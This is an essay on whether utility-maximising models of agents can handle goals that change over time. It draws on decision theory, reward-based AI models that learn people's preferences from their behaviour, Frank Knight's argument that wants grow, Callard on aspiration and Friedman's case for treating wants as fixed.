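# Unstable and self-changing goals as a problem for utility-maximising models of agents

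## Utility functions and the assumption that goals stay fixed

Economists, decision theorists and designers of AI systems commonly describe a rational agent as something that has goals and picks the actions most likely to serve them. An agent here is anything that chooses, such as a shopper or a chess program. Models usually represent its goals with a utility function, a rule that gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers, and most models keep that function fixed throughout. People do not obviously fit this description, since they acquire tastes, lose ambitions, change religion and grow up. Economists have long faced this problem. Frank Knight argued in 1922 that human wants, which later writers call preferences, change and grow by their nature, but Milton Friedman still treated them as fixed. The problem has returned in AI research, where engineers build systems that pursue their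 own goals and systems that infer people's goals.

### From a ranking to a number

An agent's preferences rank one option above another, or rank the two as equal. These comparisons form an ordering if they are complete and transitive. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two of the options. Transitivity requires that if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she also finds C at least as good as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if both conditions hold. Options that can be ranked in a line can be given numbers that increase along it, with tied options sharing a number. If she instead preferred B to A, C to B, and A to C, then A would need a number greater than itself.

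Both conditions can be disputed. Some people probably can't compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. An agent who prefers A to C, C to B and B to A will pay a little to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, which leaves her with A again and less money. The argument assumes that she holds all three preferences at once.

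So far the numbers record order and nothing else, which is too little for choices that involve risk. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, extracted more by way of lotteries. Suppose a traveller ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds which she takes. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale. Give Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, and Bangkok gets 0.75. The expected utility of any lottery is then the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability, summed over the prizes:

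EU = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + …

A traveller might assign a utility of 0 to Amsterdam, 0.75 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff. If a travel agent offers her either a certain trip to Bangkok or a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 40 per cent chance of Amsterdam, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so she should choose Bangkok. If the chance of Cardiff rises to 80 per cent, she should choose the lottery. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so a scale from 1 to 5 with Bangkok at 4 would lead to the same choices, but the ratios between the gaps in utility must stay the same.

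Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit this formula if and only if they meet completeness, transitivity and two further conditions. Continuity requires that for any three ranked options some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never reverses their order. The agent need not calculate anything, as long as her preferences meet these conditions. All four conditions apply to a single ordering at one moment, so a traveller could meet them today and meet them again tomorrow with a different ordering. People add the assumption that goals stay fixed when they apply the theory to choices spread over days or years.

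### Two Fridays

Suppose Nadia's canteen serves the same two dishes, beef stew and lentils, at the same price every Friday. She chooses the stew one week and the lentils the next. The first choice suggests that the stew has higher utility for her, and the second suggests that the lentils do, but no single utility function can rank each dish above the other.

Economists who infer preferences from choices, an approach known as revealed preference, rely on a consistency condition called the Weak Axiom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a person who picks X when Y is also on the menu must not pick Y and leave X from any menu that offers both. A diner who chooses stew over lentils one Friday and lentils over stew the next violates this condition. She may be indifferent between them. The simplest method of inferring preferences counts X as at least as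 good as Y whenever the agent picks X with Y available, so it would treat her as indifferent. But if she pays a small surcharge for the stew one week and for the lentils the next, indifference can't explain her choices. She may have made a slip, or she may have a different utility function each Friday.

Assigning Nadia two utility functions removes the contradiction. But if her function may differ every Friday, any sequence of lunches is consistent with maximising utility, and what she ate last week is no evidence about what she will want next week. An observer can infer a single utility function from someone's choices only by assuming that it stayed the same throughout the observations.

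People often reverse their judgements even where the stakes seem to call for settled views. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to hinder recall. Among the 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, within about two weeks, answers to a repeated case differed from the person's own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often where there were considerations on both sides. Some of this must be noise, since people have little time to change their minds between two showings in one session. But when the researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, the models became less similar as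 the gap between sessions grew, which noise alone should not produce. Some participants came to weigh fewer factors as the sessions went by, which could mean that their views were maturing or that they were getting bored.

### Four changes of goal

Suppose that Nadia did not slip. Ordinary speech would have it that her goals changed, but four quite different things might have happened.

She may have heard that the stew made two colleagues ill. Suppose that stew which agrees with her has a utility of 1, stew which makes her ill has 0, and lentils have 0.7. On the first Friday she gave the stew a 95 per cent chance of being fine, so its expected utility was 0.95. After the news she gives it a 50 per cent chance, so its expected utility falls to 0.5 and she chooses the lentils. Her choice changes because she has new information, while the utility of each outcome stays the same. Expected utility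 theory handles this easily.

A woman learns from her doctor that her cholesterol is high and sets out to lower it. She did not have this goal a week ago, and it may affect what she eats for years. But it is an instrumental goal, which she pursues only because it serves her existing goal of staying well. If the surgery tells her that it mixed up the samples, she drops the new goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and who may well lose the preference if she stops believing this.

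A third possibility is that she spent the week on a friend's farm, thought about what she saw, and came to care about cattle for their own sake, which gave her a new final goal. She always knew where beef came from, and a phone call correcting a fact would not undo the change. She now prefers lentils even to stew that agrees with her.

Alternatively, her brother might have hired a hypnotist who planted the same concern for cattle in her without her knowledge, assuming hypnosis can do this. She would then rank every outcome just as she would after the farm. Her utility function would be the same in both cases, because it records only how she ranks outcomes, not how she came to rank them that way. Anyone who thinks the change made through hypnosis deserves less respect than the change made at the farm must find the reason outside the function. The distinction between the two cases is also not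 sharp, since the friend may have invited her in the hope of exactly this result.

Only the farm and the hypnotist produce a preference change in the strict sense, a change in how an agent ranks outcomes that neither new information nor new circumstances explain. Such changes are harder to model than changes of belief. When Nadia learns something, the utilities of outcomes stay fixed, and probability theory determines how the expected utility of every option changes. There is no comparable rule for a change in taste. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who liked mustard A best, then B, then C grows tired of A and comes to like C better than A. The new ordering may be C, A, B or C, B, A, and the change in taste doesn't determine which.

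Some economists deny that such changes occur. The encyclopedia cites evidence against this view, including changes in behaviour with blood sugar, hormones and age, and people's memories of loving things they no longer love. Blood sugar is weak evidence, since a hungry person who wants food may rank eating when hungry exactly as she always did. Growing up is better evidence, since it would be strange to hold that an adult feels differently about toys than she did as a child only because her beliefs about them have changed.

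### Reward functions and value learning

AI researchers usually represent goals over time with a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent acts, and a reward function that scores each step. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be its position and which rooms are dirty, the actions its movements, and the reward one point for every room it cleans. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. This sum plays the same role as the traveller's utility, but covers a whole run of decisions. In the standard definition, the reward function doesn't change over time, so the same step from the same state earns the same score on the first day and the thousandth. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable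 Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from this definition.

A designer can write a reward function for clean floors, but not for everything a person would want from an assistant. Value learning is an attempt to solve this problem by having the system use people's behaviour, choices or feedback to infer what they want, and then act on what it infers. One long-standing formal version is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer records a person's actions in each state and looks for a reward function that would make those actions the best choices, or nearly the best.

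*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour. For example, a person who goes for B may like B or may dislike A. An observer who assumes one unchanging reward function can pool a thousand observations to narrow the possibilities. If the function may differ at every step, the observer can't pool observations in this way, because each one bears on a separate function. The assumption is therefore common partly because it is convenient, but also because it helps to resolve this ambiguity. Methods that drop it need another restriction, such as assuming that the rewards switch as seldom as the evidence allows.

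Even research on people whose behaviour changes tends to treat their reward function as fixed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a film service user who samples several genres to find out what she likes before settling on thrillers. In their model, she has one true reward function throughout and gets better at acting on it. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can still learn which option is best for her, in the simplest version by guessing that it is the one she chose last. But for any method of estimating how much she values the other options, there is a possible learner on whom the accumulated error grows in proportion to time. Useful estimates become possible under a stronger assumption, that the odds of her choosing a film rise in a known way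 with how good she currently thinks it is. Neither assumption would let the observer tell whether she discovered that thrillers had suited her all along or acquired the taste by watching them, since both could leave the same record.

Newer methods let rewards vary within a single record of behaviour. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a 2026 paper on learning from demonstrations, gives the examples of a student whose goals shift between phases of a problem and clinicians whose priorities change with the patient's condition. One method it reviews divides the record into sub-tasks and fits a reward function to each. But a clinician who turns from stabilising a patient to preventing a relapse has probably changed only an instrumental goal. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that existing techniques pick up beliefs, moods and appetite along with preferences, so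 a person who declines breakfast because she has just eaten it may appear to have a new reward function. They think such shifts should generally not count as real changes, but that separating them out in practice is very hard.

### Refute, limit or enlarge

A changing goal might refute the utility-maximising model, limit it, or only call for a larger utility function. If people had no lasting utility function, the model would be false as a description of them. It is harder to refute as a standard of rational choice, because the critic must show that changing one's final goals can be rational, not merely that people do it. A milder view is that the model applies only while an agent's utility function stays fixed, which in Nadia's case may be an afternoon or the length of a project.

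The remaining reply is that the modeller described the outcomes in too little detail. If the outcomes include facts about Nadia herself, one utility function covers both Fridays. She ranks stew above lentils while she doesn't care about cattle, and lentils above stew once she starts caring about them. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity in a similar way, arguing that if the context changes how an agent sees an option, the description of the option should include the context.

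Carroll and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process this enlargement is always available. Their construction starts with any way of scoring whole histories, including histories in which the person's reward function changes. Each state contains everything that has happened so far, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score of the complete history. The result is an ordinary decision process with a single reward function and the same best policies as before. The proof is sound, but it takes the scoring method as given. Somebody must first decide whether to score a history in which the hypnotist succeeds and Nadia is content by the concerns she had or by the ones she was given.

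Defining outcomes to include enough history also weakens the model as a description of behaviour, because every possible sequence of lunches then maximises some utility function and the model rules none of them out. To make a prediction, the modeller has to add a claim about how what Nadia does and experiences this week affects what she will want the next.

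## Frank Knight's case that wants change and grow by nature

Frank Knight, an American economist who later taught at the University of Chicago, doubted that anyone could turn a claim of that kind into a scientific law. In *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, Knight (1922) argued that human wants were the part of the problem economists knew least about, although they usually begin by treating wants as known.

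The "economic interpretation" of his title is the theory, popular among socialists at the time, that economic motives determine the course of history. Knight treated it as a theory about motives in general. If people simply have certain wants, and everything they do is an attempt to satisfy them, then we can only ask how efficiently they satisfy those wants. Ethics would become a kind of higher economics. Knight thought this conclusion depended on whether a science can take wants as given.

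### The argument of 1922

His reasoning has four steps:

1. A science must be about things that "stay put". Otherwise its statements stop being true soon after someone makes them.
2. Economists treat wants as things of this kind. They assume that a want holds still at least while the person acts on it, so that it can count as the cause of what she does.
3. Wants change and grow by their nature.
4. Wants are therefore provisional data at best, and economists who start from them can say very little about what people will actually do.

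Knight's opening step is too strong as it stands, because something can change and still follow a fixed rule. Astronomers predict the positions of planets, and doctors have charts of how children grow. Knight therefore has to show both that wants change and that they follow no rule in changing. He believes both, and writes that the circumstances that lead a person to adopt an aim are largely accidents, which nobody can reduce to law. He adds that people who weigh their wants against each other end up criticising their own standards, which is quite unlike comparing fixed quantities. But he defends the claim that wants change at much greater length than the claim that no law governs the change.

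According to Knight, the ordinary person wants "more, and better wants" more than she wants to satisfy the ones she already has. For example, someone might learn enough Italian to order dinner on holiday, find that she would like to follow the conversation at the next table, and two years later want to read Dante. Each aim she achieves satisfies an old want and helps produce a new one. Knight adds that people strive more for what they think they ought to want than to satisfy their untrained preferences. In a 1923 essay that Coker and Emmett quote in *Frank Knight and the Origins of Public Choice*, he called the desire for wants of the "right" kind our most troublesome want.

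### Growth and salesmanship

Other economists had already complained that wants are not fixed. J. M. Clark observed in 1918 that one department of a firm creates the desires that the other departments satisfy. Thorstein Veblen, the best-known critic of the economics of the day, blamed advertisers and salesmen. Knight considered Clark's position the closest to his own, but he did not share the regret that usually came with such complaints.

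The regret makes sense if satisfaction is the only good, an assumption Knight rejects. Suppose a man owns three shirts and wants only three, until an advertiser persuades him that he needs five. He is as well dressed as before but less content. Knight agrees that, on this assumption, the advertiser has harmed him and he would do best to want as little as possible. But a man who takes up the violin also acquires wants he can't yet satisfy, such as for a better instrument and a better ear, and he would not want to lose them.

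If sellers manufacture wants, people's wants should settle down once the sellers leave them alone, whereas if Knight is right, those wants would keep growing without any advertising. Both causes may be at work in the same person, and they are hard to separate in practice because advertisers sell well to people who are already looking for something new to want. A utility function won't help to separate them either, just as it couldn't distinguish Nadia's week on the farm from the hypnotist's work.

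Veblen differed from Knight on another point, which matters more for the argument. In *The Limitations of Marginal Utility*, Veblen (1909) criticised economists who explain prices by the satisfaction people expect from one more unit of a good. He argued that because these economists take ownership, contract and habits of thought as given, they can describe how people adjust to a change but not how it came about. He wanted economists to trace causes. People respond to their circumstances by forming habits, the habits alter the circumstances, and people respond again. He thought this sequence had some consistency because the underlying traits of human nature stay "substantially unchanged" throughout.

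For Veblen, the instability of wants gives economists something more to study. Knight agreed that one can trace how people came to want what they want, but he called the result history and doubted that history has laws. He offered little support for that doubt, though his conclusion that wants are beyond the reach of science depends on it.

### Three candidates for a final end

In the middle of his essay, Knight rejects three proposals about what permanent thing all wants might serve. If there were such a thing, a defender of fixed data could grant that particular wants come and go without giving up the position.

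Knight disputes the proposal that people act, at bottom, to make a living. If "a living" means life as people actually live it, it includes recreation, culture and religion, and the term excludes nothing. If it means what the body needs, it is unclear whether the survival that counts is the individual's or the group's, and whether the group must grow or only keep up its numbers. A "decent minimum" is vaguer still. People also don't behave as if survival came first. Members of one society will starve or freeze before they adopt the diet and dress of another, and Knight finds it hard to name a motive for which people do not regularly throw their lives away. He thinks it closer to the truth to say that people live in order to act.

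Psychologists of the period explained motives by inherited instincts. Knight replies that a science of instincts would need a definite list of them, and no two theorists agreed on one. An animal in danger may fight or run, so the theorists credit it with an instinct for each, but we still can't predict which it will do in a particular case. Human motives fall into opposed pairs in the same way. People want to be like others and to be different, and they want both company and solitude.

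Knight disputes the view that everyone seeks pleasure by asking what share of ordinary spending on food, clothes or housing makes anybody feel better, or is even supposed to. He thinks the share falls as people grow richer. People who have nothing to worry about, he says, soon find something, whether by falling in love, hunting lions or setting off for the North Pole. In a long note he retells Plutarch's story of King Pyrrhus, who was preparing to attack Rome when his adviser Cineas asked what he would do after winning. Pyrrhus said he would take Sicily, then Libya and Carthage, and after that they would drink and be merry. Cineas asked what stopped them from doing so now. Plutarch reports that the question pained Pyrrhus, but he went to war anyway.

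Knight overstates some of this, and all of it rests on reflection rather than empirical study. It also doesn't prove that wants change by nature. A utility function only has to rank outcomes, so it can put honour above survival and a hard campaign above an evening's drinking. A king who had held exactly that ranking since boyhood would have behaved just as Pyrrhus did. People could lack any common purpose and still each have a fixed, untidy set of wants. But Knight does remove the easiest reasons for thinking that something fixed must underlie people's wants. If every want served survival or comfort, an economist could let the particular wants vary and base a model on those two aims.

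### The chess player

Knight compares ordinary conduct to a game of chess. A chess player acts as if nothing in life mattered more than taking her opponent's pieces. This aim explains her moves, and an observer who knew of it could predict some of them. Yet she would readily admit that it isn't final, and when the game is over she puts the pieces back in the box and stops caring about them. Knight holds that civilised people pursue most of their aims this way, in earnest for the time being but more or less aware that the aims are provisional.

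The chess example shows that aims are provisional, but not that final goals change. Taking pieces is an instrumental goal. It serves winning, and winning serves a pleasant evening, so the player can drop the aim at the end of the game without any change in her preferences. Knight would ask what the pleasant evening serves, and he doubts that anyone could finish the series by naming an end that explains the rest. Behind all our aims he finds only a restlessness that makes each of us "an aspiring rather than a desiring being", a description he calls unscientific and unsatisfactory. But a person who cannot say what she finally wants may still want the same thing all her life.

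Knight had come closer to showing that a year earlier, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). There he also compared life to a game, but he added that people take up their objectives, such as getting an education or making money, more or less at random. Once they set out to reach a goal, he wrote, it becomes an absolute value and absorbs their lives. Knight gives no cases, but most readers will be able to think of someone like a clerk who starts saving for a house and ends up caring about the money itself, long after he could have bought the house. The clerk has turned an instrumental goal into a final one. This is a preference change in the strict sense, since he has learned nothing new about money.

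In the same pages, Knight says that a science of conduct needs "enduring and stable motives", a requirement he would repeat in 1922. He doubts that human life provides them. He thinks people want interesting experiences more than they want the things they say they want, and that part of what interests them is novelty and surprise. Economic life in particular depends on stable wants because production takes time, and the longer it takes, the more it depends on the assumption that wants will not change. For example, a shipyard starts building a liner years before the first passenger boards, so the liner's owner has to predict what travellers will want by then.

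Knight distinguishes this kind of change from the coming and going of appetite. A shopper buys according to how much food matters to her over the weeks ahead, not how hungry she is at the counter, and over those weeks hunger averages out into a steady rate of consumption. Knight suggests imagining a person who has to plan her whole year on the first of January and then live by the plan. She could allow for hunger, because it returns on schedule. She would have trouble if her wants had changed so much by June that she would have made a different plan.

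### What is left for economics

None of this led Knight to give up economic theory. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* he confessed that he was "very much of an irrationalist" about human behaviour, then built an account of choice and exchange that he expected to differ very little from Alfred Marshall's standard textbook. Its central law is that people divide their time and money so that the last portion spent in each direction is worth the same to them. In 1923 he agreed to write for a collection by the institutionalists, the school of economists who followed Veblen. Fiorito and Vatiero, in *Frank H. Knight on social values in economic consumption*, quote a letter in which he described his chapter as a defence of "the old-fashioned theory" against them. His textbook *The Economic Organization*, first printed privately in 1933, still describes wants as the motive power of the whole economic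 process, in a passage that DBx (2025) reproduces in *Quotation of the Day*. Knight (1952) held the same position thirty years after the essay on ethics, writing in *Institutionalism and Empiricism in Economics* that "there is a place for abstract price theory, but it is a limited place."

Economics is limited to the form of conduct and leaves out its content. Economists can say that people prefer more wealth to less, but only because "wealth" stands for whatever people want at the time. They can also say that people spread their income over many wants in whatever way satisfies them best. Knight thought both statements were true but nearly empty, and neither can be used to predict whether a particular good, such as hats, will sell next spring.

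Knight sends the reader to biology, social psychology and above all the history of culture to learn what people want and how they came to want it. He leaves the question of whether those wants are any good to a separate activity, which he calls the criticism of values. He argues that it can't be a science, because anyone who criticises an end needs a standard, and if the standard is just another end that somebody happens to have, the critic has only found that two ends conflict. He compares it to literary criticism, which has no rules beyond using good judgement but in which some opinions are still better than others. In an archived passage that Econlib quotes, he reversed the old saying that there is no disputing about tastes and claimed that value judgements are the only thing people can dispute about.

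Knight's account of goodness may leave readers unsatisfied. The best test he can offer comes from the philosopher James Tufts, who held that a thing is good if good people approve of it on reflection, and that people are good if they choose and do the good. Knight knew this was circular, and he quotes another philosopher, Ralph Barton Perry, who expressed amazement at it.

### Weeks and years

Knight himself supplies the most useful reply to his argument. Early in the essay he complains that economists quarrel needlessly because they forget that a factor that hardly changes over a short period can be treated as a constant for that period and as a variable over a longer one. Wants are an obvious example. A person's tastes at fifty may have little in common with her tastes at twenty, but a baker can still rely on her wanting roughly the same bread on Thursday as on Wednesday. Knight makes a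 similar point in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, where he writes that the picture of people pursuing things they really want seems to fit an individual "if the time is short enough".

Read this way, the argument limits the model of fixed wants without refuting it, and Milton Friedman, who studied under Knight, later argued for working within that limit. The limit also matters less for markets than for individuals. Every year some people give up tennis and others take it up, but a racket maker can ignore who they are as long as the numbers balance.

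Choices whose results arrive slowly, such as building the liner, choosing a career or having a child, are hard to fit inside the limit. Choices meant to change the chooser's own wants are harder to deal with, because shortening the period doesn't help. Suppose a man signs up for ten evening classes on poetry so that he will come to care about it. An economist who holds his wants constant for those ten weeks leaves out his reason for taking the course.

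### Whose wants grow

Knight says that wants grow from "an inherent inner necessity", so the wants of people everywhere should grow. His evidence comes mostly from people familiar to him: American households and their grocery bills, the man in the street, and the heroes of European literature. He presents this evidence as plain fact and measures nothing. The modern evidence is also thin. Keswani and colleagues found that people's judgements about kidney patients drifted, but this does not show that anyone was moving towards views they thought better.

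Knight's own historical writing creates a further difficulty. Coker and Emmett report that in lectures he gave in 1958, Knight described the idea of progress as recent. In his account, medieval people inherited largely fixed values and had to decide only whether and how to conform to them. If that is right, the restless growth of wants looks like a habit of modern societies. Knight had earlier suggested in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that the habit might pass, speculating that the Western fever of achievement was near its peak and would give way to a calmer enjoyment of thought, beauty and joy for their own sakes.

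The desire to want the right things may be very widespread even if the open-ended growth that Knight describes is not. A medieval novice who entered a monastery, for example, accepted a fixed standard and spent years trying to make his desires meet it. He wanted better desires, but it did not occur to him that the standard itself might improve.

The ancient advice to want less is a harder problem for Knight. He notes that Greek and Hindu thinkers concluded long ago that repressing desire is more satisfactory than trying to satisfy it. He uses this against the pleasure theory, arguing that people would take the advice if they sought contentment, and they don't. But some people did take it, and religious orders have been built on it. Knight restricts his claim to people who have not sapped their vitality by unnatural living or by too much of "a certain kind of thinking", so he could presumably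 dismiss a contented hermit as someone who has done too much of that thinking. The hermit may be trying to improve his wants by having fewer, which fits "better" but contradicts "more" in Knight's phrase "more, and better wants".

### Is the want for better wants itself fixed?

If Knight is right that people want better wants all their lives, then that one want seems to stay the same. An economist could write a utility function that assigns high value to improving one's tastes, and treat every other change in wants as a step towards that.

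Some of Knight's less famous writings support the reply that basic wants stay the same while the goods that satisfy them change. In 1931 he wrote a paper on consumption for a conference of social scientists and explained its plan in a letter. Fiorito and Vatiero report that in the letter he said people use very different goods to satisfy essentially the same wants, so anyone looking for something stable from one period to the next must look beneath the goods, to wants such as conformity, distinction, power and prestige. He also pointed out that if everyone's income rises together, nobody gains on anybody else. Together, these remarks suggest how wants can seem to grow when they haven't. A family that wants to stand out in its street buys a car, and when every house has a car, it wants a bigger one. The family wants different things over time, but always for the sake of distinction. Economists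 later built a method on replies of this sort. Hart (2019) cites the historian Ross Emmett's view that Knight would have rejected that method completely.

A desire for better wants is harder to account for than a desire for a bigger car, because "better" needs a standard. There may be a fact about which wants are better for a person, which she discovers over time. Knight leans this way when he says that we strive "to find our real wants, more than to get what we want" (quoted in Econlib, 2013). But wants that can be discovered already exist, so a fixed utility function can describe them. A woman who discovers at forty that she has always been suited to teaching, for example, has gained information. Alternatively, there may be no such fact, and better wants may merely be the ones a person will approve of once she has them. In that case, a successful hypnotist improves people's wants as surely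 as a good education does.

Knight denies both that there are absolute values and that every desire is as good as every other. He says that we must learn to think of standards whose validity is "of a more subtle kind". In 1934, in a passage that Coker and Emmett quote, he added that people partly redefine every end in the course of achieving it, and that this is one reason they enjoy the pursuit. On this view, a fixed want for better wants would be a want for something that nobody can describe until she has made some progress towards it. A utility function could still include this want, but it would assign high value to "improvement" without specifying which outcomes count as improvements, so it would yield no predictions.

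Knight's student James Buchanan, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, applied the point to choice in 1964. He argued that a person whose utility function is complete in advance has nothing left to decide, so her choosing is mechanical, while a person whose function is incomplete makes real decisions that nobody can predict. By 1978, according to Coker and Emmett, he was dividing human behaviour into two kinds. The first, like a squirrel's, serves survival and comfort, and he was content to describe it as maximising. The second he called "becoming", remarking that his dog had no wish to be a different sort of dog, whereas people sometimes wish to be different and spend time and money on it. This position is more modest than Knight's because it leaves part of life to the fixed utility function. Buchanan still doesn't explain how anyone can aim sensibly at wants she doesn't yet have.

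### Callard on aspiration

The philosopher Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) gives the fullest modern account of how a person might do so. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. It mostly bores her now, and she may have to bribe herself to sit through a symphony. She isn't there for the grade or to impress her friends, and would think she had failed if she got the grade but was still bored.

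This student has no obvious reason to listen. The value of the music would be a good reason, but she can't yet appreciate it. Her existing wants, such as wanting a good grade, would justify only enough listening to pass. Callard argues that the student acts on a proleptic, or anticipatory, reason, which has two sides. One side appeals to what moves her now, perhaps a picture of herself as the sort of person who goes to concerts. The other is the value she hopes to grasp later. She knows that her present motive is a stand-in for a better one, and she expects to outgrow it. The value she is working towards, which she still sees only dimly, sets the standard for judging how well she is doing.

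Knight asserted that wants can grow in a way that is neither accidental nor the work of salesmen, but he never explained how. Callard describes one such way, which she calls aspiration. It is slow, deliberate work that people undertake in some parts of their lives, quite unlike picking up an objective at random. Her claim is narrower than Knight's because she does not present aspiration as the inner nature of every want.

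The main objection is that the student's existing wants can explain everything she does. She already wants to enjoy things that are worth enjoying, and people whose judgement she trusts have told her that music is one of them. She enrols for the same reason she would try a restaurant they recommended. On this view she has one set of preferences throughout and is only unsure how good music will be.

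Callard considers explanations of this sort and thinks they miss how the student regards her own boredom. The student concludes that her ear is lacking and keeps listening, whereas a diner who dislikes the food concludes that the restaurant is not for her. This difference is real, but it does not settle the matter, because someone who trusts her teachers enough will also blame her ear for the boredom, just as a beginner who gets a strange answer in arithmetic suspects herself before she suspects the textbook.

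The objection is less convincing when the change would make a person lose what she now cares about. An ambitious lawyer feels drawn to a religious order and expects that after some years in it she will find her present ambitions childish. That outcome is a disaster by the standard of those ambitions. If she joins, explaining her choice by wants she already had requires supposing that one of them was strong enough to outweigh her ambitions. She may have had such a want all along, but if the only evidence for it is that she entered the order, it explains her choice no better than saying that her wants had begun to change.

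## Milton Friedman's case for taking wants as fixed

Milton Friedman accepted that wants change, much as Knight described, but he built his economics on fixed wants. His textbook *Price Theory* grew out of his lectures at Chicago and appeared in 1962, with an enlarged edition in 1976. He opens its second chapter by granting, citing Marshall, that wants are both a cause and a result of what people do, as when a violinist comes to want a better instrument. He writes that "a fundamental want is for more wants", and adds that people can never satisfy all their wants and that nobody can define an absolute minimum standard of living. Knight made similar points, though Friedman doesn't name him in the passage.

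Friedman takes wants as fixed for two reasons. First, he leaves the study of how wants form to psychologists and says the economist's task is "to trace the consequences of any given set of wants". Second, he considers an abstraction legitimate if it sheds light on events and helps economists predict them.

The first reason depends on the second. People can divide a job only if each can finish a part without undoing someone else's. A bricklayer and a roofer can divide the work on a house because roofing leaves the walls as they were. But if what people buy this year changes what they want next year, an economist who traces the consequences of one set of wants will soon reach a different set and need the psychologist again. Friedman seems to recognise this, since he says the case for the abstraction rests "ultimately" on what it explains and predicts.

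### The test by prediction

The second reason applies a general argument from Friedman's 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the events it is meant to explain, and that it doesn't matter whether its assumptions describe the world accurately. No theory can be completely realistic, since a theory of the wheat market, for example, would then have to include the colour of each trader's eyes. Economists include costs and leave out eye colour because costs make more difference to what traders do, and they can only know this by checking which factor improves their predictions. An assumption therefore only needs to be a good enough approximation for the purpose in hand.

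Friedman draws a comparison with the physics of falling bodies. The formula s = ½gt² gives the distance s that a body falls in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It assumes a vacuum, but in air it still works well for a cricket ball dropped from a roof, though badly for a feather. The air pressure is about fifteen pounds per square inch in both cases, so whether it is small enough to ignore depends on what is falling.

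On this view, a critic of the fixed-wants model has to produce a theory with changing wants that predicts better. The fact that wants change is not itself an objection. Friedman would also have given little weight to a survey in which shoppers reported that their tastes had changed. He thought that asking businessmen the reasons for their decisions tested economic theory about as well as asking people in their eighties why they had lived so long would test a theory of longevity.

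By the same argument, an assumption can be good enough for one problem but not for another. Friedman's example is the cigarette industry. He expected that an economist could predict how a permanent tax increase would affect retail prices by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors, firms that sell an identical product and are too small to influence its price. That assumption would have been a poor guide to the same firms during the Second World War. Their costs must have risen while the government capped their prices, so perfect competitors would have made fewer cigarettes. The actual firms made more, presumably to keep their market share and the prestige of their brands. Friedman complained that economists had neglected the question of where their assumptions stop being good enough, and that question needs answering for the assumption of fixed wants as much as for any other.

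### A month of coffee

Suppose a government introduces a tax that raises the price of a cup of coffee by 5 per cent, from £3.00 to £3.15, and wants to know how sales will change over the next month. Last spring a poor harvest raised the price by 10 per cent, and sales fell by 4 per cent. An economist infers that each 1 per cent rise in price reduces sales by about 0.4 per cent, and predicts that the tax will reduce them by 2 per cent. As the economist Michael McPherson (1984) points out, such predictions rely on stable tastes.

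Some coffee drinkers will change their minds during the month, so the assumption is strictly false. The prediction can still be good, because the changes will be few and, like those of the tennis players, will largely balance out. Even if the changes mostly run one way, the estimate of the tax's effect can be about right. Suppose a fashion for tea cuts coffee sales by 3 per cent that month, and would have done so without the tax. Sales then fall by about 5 per cent in total, so a forecast of total sales based on the tax alone is wrong, but the estimate of how much the tax reduced sales is still about right.

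A change in wants caused by the tax itself would be more serious. If coffee drinkers took the tax as a sign that decent people drink tea, and so came to dislike coffee, their response to last spring's harvest would no longer show how they respond to the tax. A month of slightly more expensive coffee is unlikely to change their wants in this way.

An accurate prediction would not prove that wants had stayed the same. Friedman says that any finite body of evidence fits infinitely many hypotheses, and he uses a tax as an example. If the price of a good rises by exactly the amount of a new tax, the demand curve (the schedule of how much people would buy at each price) may have been stable, or it may have moved by just enough to offset some other change. Friedman would choose between such hypotheses partly by their simplicity, which favours the stable curve, and this seems reasonable for a single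 month.

### Ten years of advertising or schooling

Treating wants as fixed works much less well over ten years if something is acting directly on them. Suppose the coffee companies advertise heavily for a decade and sales rise by half, while prices and incomes hardly change. An economist who assumed fixed wants would have predicted roughly level sales. She can correct her forecasts by including advertising as another cause of sales, and after studying enough campaigns she may predict their results well.

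Even if an economist correctly predicts both coffee sales and the change in coffee drinkers' tastes, she can't say whether the drinkers are better off. They now spend a good deal of money on something they love but didn't much care for at the start, so the answer depends on whether she judges by their old wants or their new ones. Friedman's test, which judges a theory by its predictions, can't settle which wants should count.

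Schooling raises the same problem even when no one is selling anything. Suppose a town council can pay for ten years of either violin lessons or league football for its eight-year-olds. Most of the children would prefer football at eight, but after ten years of either activity they would rank that one first. If the council waits until they are eighteen to ask whether it chose well, they will say yes whichever activity it chose.

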